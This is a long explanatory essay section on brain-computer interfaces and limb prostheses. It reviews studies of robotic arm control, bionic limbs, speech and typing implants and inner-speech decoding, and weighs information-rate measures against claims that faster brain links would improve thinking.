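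Flesher, Downey and colleagues (2021) tested how much tactile feedback helps in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*. A man with a spinal cord injury used a robotic arm to pick up and move objects in a standard clinical test of arm function. The median trial time was 20.9 seconds without the feedback and 10.2 seconds with it, mostly because he spent less time trying to grasp the object. The decoder read the same motor cortex in both conditions, so the improvement came from the feedback.

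### Moving the user's own hand

Some systems move the user's own arm instead of a robotic one. *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a 2017 study in which surgeons gave a 53-year-old man two electrode arrays in the motor cortex and 36 electrodes in the muscles of his paralysed arm. A decoder turned his brain signals into stimulation of the muscles, and a motorised support held the arm up. He moved single joints to their targets in 80–100% of attempts, though he was slower at some other movements.

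*A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double neural bypass" tested for more than three years in a 42-year-old man who had broken his neck in a diving accident. He had two electrode arrays in the motor cortex and three in the somatosensory cortex. When he tried to open or close his right hand, a stimulator on his forearm moved it for him. Force sensors in his palm controlled the current delivered to his cortex, which let him feel his sister's hand as he held it. His hand muscles responded too weakly for him to hold most everyday objects, so the team built a brace that bends his index and middle fingers with artificial tendons. Using the brace, he drank from a cup and fed himself.

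The artificial touch was crude but useful. Two of the three sensory arrays produced no sensation, and single electrodes on the third produced only weak sensations, so the team stimulated several electrodes together. In one test, the man couldn't see his hand and had to lift his arm only if he felt a hollow eggshell in his grasp. He was right every time with stimulation and did no better than guessing without it.

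His decoder also ran for five months without retraining, which is unusually long, and identified his attempted movements with an accuracy of up to 84.6%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues achieved this partly by using only the ten of 128 motor electrodes whose signals had been most consistent across training, and by distinguishing only four states (rest, open, close and reach). More electrodes carried useful signals on any given day, but those signals weren't stable over time.

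Some of his recovery did not depend on decoding. Before using the implant for movement, the team stimulated his spinal cord through the skin while he exercised. Over about 35 weeks, the strength with which he could bend his right elbow rose by 86%, and his left by 62%. This allowed him to bring his hands to his face, which he must do to feed himself. Later stimulation of the cortex, spine and skin together restored some feeling in his right wrist, though his fingers stayed numb. The improvement lasted for more than two months after the stimulation stopped. According to Antena 3's *Un bărbat paralizat şi-a recăpătat mobilitatea mâinilor cu ajutorul unei tehnologii inovatoare*, outside scientists praised the combination of methods but pointed out that it involved one person and that his recovery was incomplete.

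A much simpler device is already on sale. China's regulator approved the NEO implant in March 2026 after tests in 32 patients, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one that July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). The implant's electrodes lie on the membrane that covers the brain and detect when the user tries to move a hand, and a robotic glove then moves the hand. Controlling the glove takes far less information than controlling an arm that can move freely in space.

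### Seven months with one decoder

The best evidence of long-term stability in controlling a robotic arm comes from a man who could not speak or move after a stroke. Natraj, Seko and colleagues (2023) describe his case in *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, a preprint of work that the journal *Cell* published in 2025. They recorded from a grid of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain while he imagined the same simple movements day after day. The patterns of activity for different movements stayed the same distance from one another, but the whole set shifted between days. To handle this drift, the team trained a network on many days of recordings, so that its training data covered the usual range of shifts.

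He controlled the robot by imagining different parts of his body, rather than by imagining that its arm was his own. He imagined his right or left thumb to push the arm one way or the other along the first axis, his head or left leg for the second axis, and his lips or tongue for the third. Imagining both middle fingers switched the same commands to the gripper, and he could then close and open it by imagining his thumbs. Each command pushed the arm, which then coasted and slowed down.

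In one task he picked up an object, turned it and set it down on a box. His median success rate was 90%, and a successful attempt typically took 61 seconds. In the other he carried an object to one of four places on a wall, with a success rate of 87.5% and a median time of 77 seconds. He also opened a cabinet, took out a cup and held it up to a water dispenser, according to the university's own account (UCSF, 2025).

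UCSF describes this as seven months without adjustment, whereas earlier devices had worked for only a day or two. Control lasted that long but got worse. His success rate on the wall task fell from 94% in the first month to 76% afterwards, and his typical time rose from 69 to 95 seconds. About eight minutes of recalibration raised his success rate to 100%. Needing so little maintenance over seven months would matter more to most users than how long the device can go without any.

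In November 2024, Neuralink announced CONVOY, a robotic-arm trial for people who already have its implant. The company has shown participants using the arm, but these demonstrations are hard to compare with the trials above, which also counted failed attempts.

### How much does the machine do?

Healthy people have controlled robotic arms with scalp electrodes, even though these record a blurred signal. In *Noninvasive Electroencephalogram Based Control of a Robotic Arm*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had 13 people reach and grasp with a robotic arm. They split each task into two simpler stages so that participants never had to control many dimensions at once.

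Another way to cope with a poor signal is to let the computer guess what the user wants. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) describes an EEG decoder combined with a second program, the copilot, which inferred the user's goal and helped to reach it. Three of the four participants had no disability and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot multiplied the rate at which participants hit targets with a cursor by 2.1 for the healthy participants and by 3.9 for the paralysed participant. In another task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks on a table (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025), and the copilot also used camera images of the blocks. The paralysed participant couldn't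 complete this task without the copilot, but succeeded 93% of the time with it.

A success rate measures the person, the link and the machine together, and a good enough copilot can raise it without any more information leaving the brain. So the scalp signal isn't necessarily better just because it produced a 93% success rate, compared with 62% for Hochberg's participant, who had electrodes in his cortex.

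In Natraj's wall task, the man steered the arm throughout without computer assistance. On a simpler task, selecting targets on a screen, he had conveyed about 1.8 bits per second. At that rate, he would convey roughly 140 bits in 77 seconds of steering. A robot that could find and grip the object unaided would need only two bits from him, to specify which of the four places he wanted. The other 138 bits describe how to get there, which a competent robot could compute itself.

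The team ran the eggshell experiment both with and without the machine's help, so it measured the machine's share more directly. The man could see a graph of his grip force and had to keep the force below a limit. His decoded command started the grasp, and a network trained by trial and error in simulation then adjusted the force. He succeeded in 87% of trials with the network on and 27% with it off. Antena 3 reported that he lifted eggshells without breaking them 87% of the time, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues scored a trial by whether the force stayed under the limit. The man could hold a conversation during the task. The gentle grip therefore came almost entirely from the machine. The experiment was also an easy case, with one kind of object and one target force that the experimenters had set in advance.

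To find out what a person contributes, experimenters can also run the copilot with random signals in place of the brain's. If it still completes the task most of the time, the user's signal matters little. The outcome will depend on how many plausible goals there are. If there is only one cup on the table, a copilot can pick the right one without the user's signal, but with ten cups it needs that signal to choose between them. The same review suggests testing future copilots where the targets are unknown or the surroundings change, since they will need more input from the user in those conditions.

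The machine's help with moving the arm is no reason for someone who wants a drink to prefer a harder way of getting it. In a healthy arm, too, reflexes and circuits in the spinal cord handle much of the detail of a movement. Users may mind, however, if the machine makes choices they wanted to make themselves.

### Signals from nerves and muscles

An amputee who tries to make a fist still sends the command, but the muscles that would carry it out are gone. A conventional powered arm uses electrodes on the skin over the remaining muscles. After an amputation above the elbow, these are mainly the biceps and triceps, so the user might have to tense the biceps to close the hand, then switch modes to bend the elbow with the same muscle.

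In targeted muscle reinnervation, a surgeon takes the nerves that used to serve the hand and arm and joins them to spare muscle, for instance in the chest. The nerves grow into the muscle over the following months. When the person tries to close the missing hand, a patch of chest muscle contracts, and electrodes on the skin detect its electrical activity. The muscle thus amplifies the nerve's signal, which is far weaker than its own.

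In *Targeted muscle reinnervation for real-time myoelectric control of multifunction artificial arms*, Kuiken, Li and colleagues (2009) had five amputees who had undergone this operation control a virtual arm. Five people with intact arms did the same using their own muscle signals. The amputees completed 96% of elbow and wrist movements in an average of 1.3 seconds, while the comparison group completed all of them in about 1.1 seconds. The amputees completed 87% of hand grips, compared with 97% for the other group.

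This gives the user better commands but doesn't by itself restore the sense of where the limb is. Muscles normally work in opposing pairs, so when one contracts, it stretches the other, and stretch sensors in both signal the joint's position to the brain. A standard amputation separates the pair. To create an agonist–antagonist myoneural interface, the surgeon sews the two muscles back together, end to end, so that contracting one stretches the other. The person can then feel the missing ankle bend, and electrodes over the two muscles control a motorised ankle.

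*Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after transtibial amputation* (Song, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared seven people who had this surgery below the knee with seven similar people who had a standard amputation. Both groups used the same kind of motorised leg. The maximum walking speed of the group with joined muscles was 41% higher, about the same as that of people with two intact legs, and this group coped better with slopes, stairs and obstacles. The surgery had restored only about 18% of the normal sensory signal from the muscles, so, as with the robotic arm, a small amount of information going back to the brain made a large difference. The study was small and the participants were not assigned to their surgery at random, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gap.

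Skin electrodes slip, and sweat changes their signal. A socket that presses on the stump can also hurt. A bone-anchored limb avoids the socket by attaching to a titanium rod in the bone, and wires can run through the rod to electrodes inside the body. Ortiz-Catalan, Mastinu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Self-contained neuromusculoskeletal arm prostheses* that four people had used such arms in daily life for three to seven years. Electrodes around a nerve gave them a sense of touch.

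A 2025 study from Hugh Herr's laboratory at MIT, *Tissue-integrated bionic knee restores versatile legged movement after amputation*, combined a bone-anchored leg and implanted electrodes with the joined muscles. Two people with above-knee amputations received the whole system. Compared with eight people who had only the muscle surgery and seven who had neither, they were better at bending the knee to a requested angle, climbing stairs and stepping over obstacles. They also felt more strongly that the leg was part of their body. Two people are too few to tell how much each component contributed.

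### Compared with an intact hand

The tasks below differ too much for a ranking, but the times give an idea of how far each system is from normal speed.

| User and system | Task | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke survivors, robotic arm (Hochberg and colleagues) | Reach and grasp a ball | 9.5 seconds |
| Man with a spinal injury, robotic arm with touch (Flesher and colleagues) | Pick up and move an object | 10 seconds |
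| Stroke survivor, robotic arm (Natraj and colleagues) | Pick up, turn and place an object | 61 seconds |
| Amputees, virtual arm (Kuiken and colleagues) | Move the elbow or wrist | 1.3 seconds |

A healthy person can reach for a ball and grasp it in about a second, and full marks on the clinical test that Flesher used require finishing each item in under five seconds. Decoding may not be the main reason a robotic arm is slower. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a paralysed man controlled virtual fingers with four degrees of freedom and moved them to their targets in about 1.6 seconds on average. Virtual fingers weigh nothing and can't drop anything, so much of the slowness of a real robotic arm probably comes from its limited speed, the lack of touch and the user's need to be careful.

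The gap is wider in dexterity. A human hand has more than 20 degrees of freedom, and the arm adds another seven. The Modular Prosthetic Limb, which Collinger's participant controlled, has 17, according to the review *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later*. At her best she controlled only ten of them, so in this case the neural interface limited dexterity more than the prosthetic hardware did.

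Reliability may matter most to users. At a 90% success rate, someone who picks up a hundred objects a day would fail about ten times. Safety rules also required Natraj's participant to stay at least six feet from the robot, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues say their system still needs a highly trained team to run it. By contrast, people already use bone-anchored arms at home.

Brain implants also have to compete with cheaper ways of controlling the same robot. *Wireless intraoral tongue control of an assistive robotic arm* (Andreasen Struijk, Egsgaard and colleagues, 2017) showed that a person with tetraplegia could control all 14 movements of a robotic arm with a device inside the mouth. Many people with spinal injuries can still move their tongues, and for them an implant has to work better by enough to justify brain surgery.

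### What limb control can say about thinking

None of these studies measured whether anyone became better at solving problems, and there is no particular reason to expect that from controlling a robotic arm. The argument for superintelligence assumes that the connection between brain and machine limits what they can do together, and that engineers can increase its capacity. For limbs, the studies support both assumptions to a degree. Users had more joints available than they could control, and the number of degrees of freedom they could control rose from one to ten in nine years. Since 2015, the main advances have been in stability, touch and assistance from the machine, and the decoders that kept working for months used only a small set of commands.

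Copilots also work better when the goal is predictable. A person reaching for a cup nearly always wants to pick it up, so a machine can supply the other 138 bits. Someone working on a new scientific problem may not know what they want until they have tried several things, which gives a machine much less information to work with. Moving an arm typically takes little information to specify the goal and much more to carry it out, but thinking may not divide up in the same way.

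No prosthetic hand described here matches an intact hand, which is the standard to beat for a healthy person. An implant might still be worth having if it worked alongside the hands. In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) are among those trying to add robotic limbs that people can use while still using their natural ones.

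## How well can people speak, type and use a computer through an implant?

Implants have restored communication more fully than they have restored arm movement. A wrong word does less damage than a dropped cup, and a language model can correct many wrong words before anyone sees them.

The strongest evidence comes from one man, Casey Harrell, who has ALS and can't reliably move his mouth or hands. In 2023, a surgeon at the University of California, Davis placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his first 22.6 months with the implant. In that time he communicated 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. Without the implant, he could communicate at 6.8 words per minute through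 an interpreter who had learned to understand his speech, or at 6.3 with a mouse that he moved with his head.

### Nearly two years at home

For the first nine months, the trial's rules required a researcher to be present, so Harrell could use the implant only a few days a week. From day 281, his carers could connect it themselves, which takes about 20 minutes. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of nine and a half hours a day. Card and colleagues write that he used it for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, but that total seems to include the earlier supervised sessions, since 364 days at 9.5 hours come to about 3,460 hours.

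Before the implant, Harrell couldn't keep up with a conversation. With it, he talked with his family, wrote emails, joined video calls and kept a full-time job, and he can now read his daughter a book. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which he wrote with Card, Harrell says that he can do everything a normal computer user does, "just slower".

News reports often quote two accuracy figures for this system. The decoder got over 99% of words right when Harrell copied sentences from a screen. In everyday use, Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, counting those he had corrected.

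In the copying test, researchers know what Harrell is trying to say and can check every word. The decoder got more than 99% of words right when he tried to say them aloud, at about 31 words per minute. When he only mouthed them, he reached about 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. Card (2026) suggests in the published replies to the paper's reviewers that trying to voice the words makes Harrell move his mouth more strongly and precisely, which may produce a clearer signal. Trying to voice them also tires him, so in daily life he switched to the faster but less accurate mouthing.

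In conversation only Harrell knows what he meant, so he rated each sentence himself:

| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Correct as decoded | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him on screen | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

He was strict about "correct" and would not give that rating to a sentence with "cat" instead of "cats". He was looser about "mostly correct", which he gave to "very decision because you will see so many jokes", a sentence that would baffle most listeners.

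These ratings suggest that the decoder got roughly 94% of his words right in everyday use. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and if errors fell at random, 94% accuracy would make about 51% of 11-word sentences perfect, close to the 53% in his ratings. Errors tend to cluster in bad sentences, so the true accuracy is probably a little lower. That is still good enough for work and family life, but it means an error at least every 17 words or so, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the copying test.

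Accuracy did not decline over time, and a higher share of sentences were correct in the later months. Khanday and colleagues used recordings from the same man, but their network's errors rose steeply in later sessions. Card's decoder used a language model and kept retraining in the background during use. Harrell needed at most 20 practice sentences at the start of a day.

Harrell may be an unusually good case. After more than 19 months, over 90% of the electrodes on each of his arrays still picked up spikes, compared with about 36% in the arrays that Hahn and colleagues followed, though the two teams may have used different criteria. He also has help from his wife, who cleans the sockets on his skull and starts the computers every morning. The four computers sit on a large wheeled rack, so he can't take the system out of the house.

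### Using the computer

Harrell moves the mouse pointer by imagining that he is moving his hand. The electrodes that decode his speech also pick up these signals, which surprised researchers who had expected to need a separate implant in the hand area. He used the pointer for about two hours a day.

He also uses an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. In a test with small targets on a screen, he conveyed information about 3.6 times as fast with the implant as with his eyes. With larger targets, the eye tracker was about 1.5 times as fast as the implant. He selects the big buttons in the system's menus by looking at them, and uses the implant for the small icons and links on his computer. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that people with late-stage ALS often lose control of their eyes and would then have to rely on the implant for everything.

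People had controlled ordinary computers through implants before Harrell. In 2018, *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* described three people who used an unmodified commercial tablet this way. Harrell's case adds thousands of hours of use for his own purposes.

### From letters to sentences

Early users typed by steering a cursor to one letter after another. The best of them managed about 8 words per minute, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. In 2021 Francis Willett's team had a paralysed man imagine writing with a pen instead, and a decoder recognised each letter. He reached 90 characters, or about 18 words, per minute. The decoder got 94% of characters right, and more than 99% after automatic correction. The pen strokes for different letters differ more than straight movements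 towards different keys, so the decoder confuses them less.

Speech is faster because one attempted word replaces a string of letters. In 2023 two teams published speech decoders in *Nature*. Pat Bennett, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, reached 62 words per minute with the decoder from Willett's team at Stanford. UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute* gives the error rate as 23.8% of words, after about 25 four-hour training sessions. News outlets reported the same study again in November 2026. The decoder from Metzger, Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute, with 25% of words wrong. At those error rates, many sentences are hard to follow.

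Accuracy depends heavily on vocabulary size, because a decoder with fewer words to choose from can work with a poorer signal. Bennett's error rate was only 9.1% when she kept to 50 words, and the San Francisco system chose from 1,024. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with ALS who had electrodes on the surface of his brain used six spoken commands to operate computer programs, though six are too few for a conversation. The decoder recognised about 91% of his commands over three months without recalibration.

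Harrell's first results came a year after Bennett's. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a decoder that reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training. The next day, after another 1.4 hours of training, it got 90.2% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and with more data it later held steady at 97.5%. Its error rate was then 2.5%, compared with about 24% for Bennett's decoder. But ALS had affected Bennett and Harrell differently, and their arrays were in different places, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better software.

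### Typing with paralysed fingers

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two paralysed people typed by attempting finger movements. The participants saw a standard keyboard with each key assigned to an up, down or curling movement of one finger, which gave 30 options across ten fingers. They tried to make the movement for a key, a neural network estimated which movement it was, and a language model corrected the resulting text. As few as 30 practice sentences were enough to calibrate the decoder.

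One participant typing through a brain implant, a man with a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other, who has ALS, reached 47 characters per minute. Smithsonian Magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts* gives the slower typist's accuracy as 81%, though it swaps the two people's diagnoses. The man with the spinal cord injury can still speak, so the device worked less well for the participant who needed it more.

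He started at 30 to 40 characters per minute and roughly tripled his speed with practice. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the decoder's design stayed the same throughout and its accuracy barely changed, so most of the gain seems to have come from the man becoming quicker at attempting finger movements. As Engelbart would have expected, a test on the first day would have measured only about a third of his final speed. Jude told Brown University that he thinks a stenographer's keyboard could make typing even faster (*Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*, 2026).

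Neuralink's participants also type by imagining finger movements, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports speeds of 40 words per minute and a company target of 140 for a new speech trial. The typing speed is a company figure that has not been peer reviewed, and it is hard to judge without an error rate. The first three participants used their implants for an average of 6.5 hours a day in one month, by Neuralink's own count in The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy*. A medical student has since used his for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate research papers.

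Academic work in this field isn't fully separate from the companies. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People* discloses that two of Jude's co-authors invented technology that Stanford has licensed to Neuralink and to Blackrock, which makes the arrays.

Edward Chang, who led the San Francisco work and had no part in the typing study, told Scientific American (*Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*) that it isn't yet clear whether decoding from hand areas or speech areas will work better. Finger movements may be easier to decode, while speech may be faster and more direct. The results so far are consistent with this.

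### A voice without text in between

Harrell's system decodes text first and reads it aloud afterwards. Words appear on his screen as he mouths them, but at the end of a sentence the computer reprocesses the whole sentence before producing the final wording. With the newest decoder this typically takes 1.8 seconds, and about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. By then the conversation may have moved on. He also can't control the tone of the synthetic voice. Harrell has asked for a portable system, no wires through the skin, and a decoder that goes straight from brain to voice.

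In November 2026 the Davis team announced that it had turned the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS directly into speech, with a delay of ten milliseconds (Johnson, *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing*). A 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to the same disease sang a musical scale through an implant. Cindy Chestek, a biomedical engineer who was not involved, called it the first such system good enough for real communication, according to Estado de Minas' *Implantes cerebrais abrem uma nova possibilidade para pacientes com ELA* (2026).

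The team reported that 94% of the words were intelligible, but that figure came from a later reanalysis, and outside experts said they still wanted real-time tests. The results were presented at a conference, where work normally gets much less scrutiny than in a journal.

A nearly instant voice also can't wait until the end of a sentence, as a text decoder can, and use the later words to decide between "pat" and "bat". Listeners can make the correction themselves, as they do on a bad phone line, so this may not matter much in conversation.

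### Inner speech

All the speech systems so far require the user to try to speak, which is exhausting for people with weak muscles. Researchers would therefore like to decode inner speech, the words people say to themselves without trying to move. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, note that inner speech activates many of the same brain areas as speaking aloud. They asked eight people in a brain scanner to imagine syllables softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas when the imagined voice was louder.

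In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested whether an implant could use this activity in four people with arrays in the motor cortex. Imagined speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The decoder turned imagined sentences into text in real time, and at best it got about 74% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. With a vocabulary of the same size, Harrell's decoder gets 96.5% right when he mouths the words.

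Participants in that test imagined sentences the researchers had given them. Kunz and colleagues also looked for unprompted inner speech. When participants counted shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up some of the numbers, presumably because they were counting in words. When participants thought more freely, the decoder made too many errors to be useful.

Even partial success in decoding inner speech raises a privacy problem, because an implant meant for attempted speech might print something the user wanted to keep private. Kunz and colleagues found that attempted and inner speech differ enough that a decoder can be trained to ignore inner speech. For people who want to use inner speech, the decoder can stay off until they imagine saying an unlikely password phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

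Paradromics has begun testing inner speech too. The first participant in its trial is a 68-year-old woman with a motor neuron disease that makes her speech very hard to understand. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a video in which she gives the researchers marriage advice ("Don't sweat the small stuff") by imagining the words without moving her lips. The company's implant has more than 400 electrodes and sends its signals wirelessly from a unit in the chest, so no wires pass through the skin. These results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed.

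Inner-speech decoding comes closer to reading thoughts than any other result from an implant in the motor cortex, but it only works on thoughts that are already in words. Someone picturing how two gears mesh may not be using words, and would have to put the idea into words before the decoder could help.

### Compared with ordinary speech and typing

The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words per minute and typing on a smartphone at 36. The implants compare as follows:

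| Method | Words per minute | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 6% of characters before autocorrection |
| Attempted speech, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 24% of words |
| Attempted speech, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | 25% of words, from a small vocabulary |
| Attempted typing, faster participant (2026) | 22 | 1.6% of words |
| Harrell copying sentences aloud (2026) | 31 | Under 1% of words |
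| Harrell copying sentences silently (2026) | 50 | 3.5% of words |

In everyday use, Harrell speaks at about a third of the normal rate, which is still much faster than the average person types on a phone. The faster typist is slower than the average phone user, and his error rate is about normal for typing. Smithsonian Magazine calls him almost as fast as able-bodied people, based on a comparison with people his own age.

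The results in this table come from only five people, who were not a random sample. Trials need volunteers who will accept brain surgery and years of research sessions, and usually carers who can help with the equipment. The gap between the two typists, who used the same method, shows how much results can vary between people.

A healthy person would need brain surgery to use any of these systems, and would then communicate more slowly and with more mistakes than by speaking. Without his implant, however, Harrell could manage fewer than seven words per minute. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) notes that his thinking had remained clear throughout his illness, so his difficulty was in expressing his thoughts. An eightfold increase in speed let him keep working and join in conversations again.

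This supports the second premise of the argument for superintelligence, that the link between a person and a computer limits what they can do together, but only for people who otherwise have almost no way to communicate with a computer. Healthy people can already dictate to a computer at 160 words per minute, and no implant has yet conveyed words faster.

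## Would a faster link between brain and computer make a person think better?

A faster link would help a healthy person think only if slow speech and typing had been holding their thinking back. This would be true even if Elon Musk is right about how fast implants will become. On 30 October 2026 he wrote that Neuralink's output "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" in a few years. According to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), the company's speech prototype was then at 75 words per minute, which is about half the speed of conversation.

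### Bits from a cursor

Researchers usually test a cursor implant on a grid of targets. The computer highlights one at random, the user selects it, and another lights up. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a guide on a fan site, gives the formula that researchers at Stanford devised for scoring this:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

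N is the number of targets. The Stanford group subtracted one from N because they had on-screen keyboards in mind, where one key is the delete key. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, because the user would have to select the delete key to remove the error.

Neuralink's version of the test is a game called Webgrid. A 35-by-35 grid has 1,225 targets, so each net correct selection counts as log₂ 1,224, or about 10.3 bits. A user who gets 12 right and two wrong in ten seconds makes one net correct selection per second and scores about 10.3 bits per second. Doubling the number of targets would add only one bit per selection, and the targets would be half the size.

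Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, scored 4.61 bits per second soon after his surgery in early 2024. Most of the implant's threads then slipped out of place. By July he had reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of his electrodes working, so the gain must have come from better software and practice.

In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, set by participant P15. Łysoń reports that three participants had beaten the company's previous record of 10.39. On a 35 by 35 grid, that rate would mean about 1.1 net correct selections per second. Neuralink also showed a "teleporting" cursor, which jumps to the target the user has in mind instead of travelling across the screen. This saves travel time, but the user still has to notice the target and react to it.

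Neuralink says the record beats most able-bodied people, but ETV Bharat points out that nobody independent has checked this comparison. According to Tesla North, Neuralink puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second. However, ElonX lists a score of 17.1 by a Neuralink employee, presumably with an ordinary mouse. So P15 may well be faster than the average mouse user, but a good mouse user is about 50% faster than P15.

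### The same words at 5 or 15 bits per second

Unlike the targets on a grid, letters in English are not equally likely. Readers can guess most letters in a sentence from the ones before them, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. English words average between five and six characters, counting the space. At one bit per character, Casey Harrell's 56 words per minute at home come to about 5 bits per second, and a healthy speaker's 150 words per minute come to about 14.

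The two methods can give very different results for the same performance. The faster of the two people who typed with attempted finger movements reached 110 characters per minute, choosing from 30 options. Ignoring his few errors, his rate was about 8.9 bits per second by the grid formula, but 1.8 by Shannon's estimate. The higher figure is right only if he could have typed random letters just as quickly. He probably couldn't, since even expert typists slow down sharply on random letters, and a language model was correcting his mistakes.

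Other estimates of speech are higher. A study of 17 languages put it at 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, an essay by two neuroscientists at Caltech, note that this figure leaves in much of the redundancy of language, so the true rate is lower. If normal speech did carry 39 bits per second, Harrell's would carry about 15. His speech would then be faster than the cursor record, whereas at one bit per character it is less than half as fast. Which implant is "faster" therefore depends on how you count. (Neither count includes tone of voice, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.)

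### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports much higher rates for the company's Connexus implant, over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds and over 100 with a delay of 11.

The implant recorded from the auditory cortex of sheep, the part of the brain that processes sound. The company's researchers played sequences of tones, and their software used the neural activity to predict which tones the sheep had heard. They calculated the mutual information between the tones and the predictions, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the tones the predictions removed. For example, if each tone were drawn from 32 equally likely ones, identifying it perfectly would remove 5 bits, so 40 tones per second would give 200 bits per second. In a demonstration, the researchers gave each letter its own sequence of five tones and decoded running text from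 a sheep's brain.

The sheep only had to hear the tones, not communicate anything. The result shows that the hardware can pick up a fast-changing signal and pass it on with little delay, which is useful to know before implanting it in a person. Paradromics says that such tests don't replace testing with users. But it also describes its rates as 10 to 20 times higher than those in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials, where people had to decide what to do and then do it.

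Neuralink's implant handles data far faster than its user conveys information. ElonX reports that the implant collects about 200 million bits per second from its electrodes and can send about one million over Bluetooth, while the user conveys about ten.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes three things people call bandwidth: the neural signals a device can record, the neural states a decoder can tell apart, and what a person can select and confirm as their own message. Recording more signals can help the decoder tell more states apart, which can help the person select and confirm more, but Jiang expects diminishing returns. Beyond some point, the limit is how quickly the person forms and confirms the next intention.

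Better hardware may still be useful even if a person conveys only ten bits per second. Angle, who runs Paradromics, compares an implant to a speed camera in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A number plate contains only a few characters, but an eight-pixel camera can't read it. Likewise, an implant may need to record millions of bits per second to get those ten right.

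### Does everyone live at ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister argue that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. If so, a faster link would have little extra information to transmit.

They measure the information rate of behaviour as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the task and everything relevant to it. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, H(A|C) is zero, because the manuscript determines every keystroke. At 120 words per minute, five characters per word and one bit per character, the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, the pair explain that this means the typist might produce any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, since it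 doesn't change the text.

They collected similar estimates for many other activities:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times with 2 to 10 lamps | 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
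| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second glimpses | 30–50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving is the most useful case here because it separates taking information in from acting on it. The solver studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and turns the faces from memory. In one record solve of 12.8 seconds, the inspection took 5.5 seconds, and solvers generally split their time about equally between the two stages. If slow hands were the bottleneck, you would expect inspection to be much quicker than turning.

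Ten bits per second is a loose summary of figures that range from 5 to 50, and the record-holders in the table are hardly typical. But this spread is small compared with Musk's ambitions. He has talked about links of megabits per second or more, at least 20,000 times the highest figure here.

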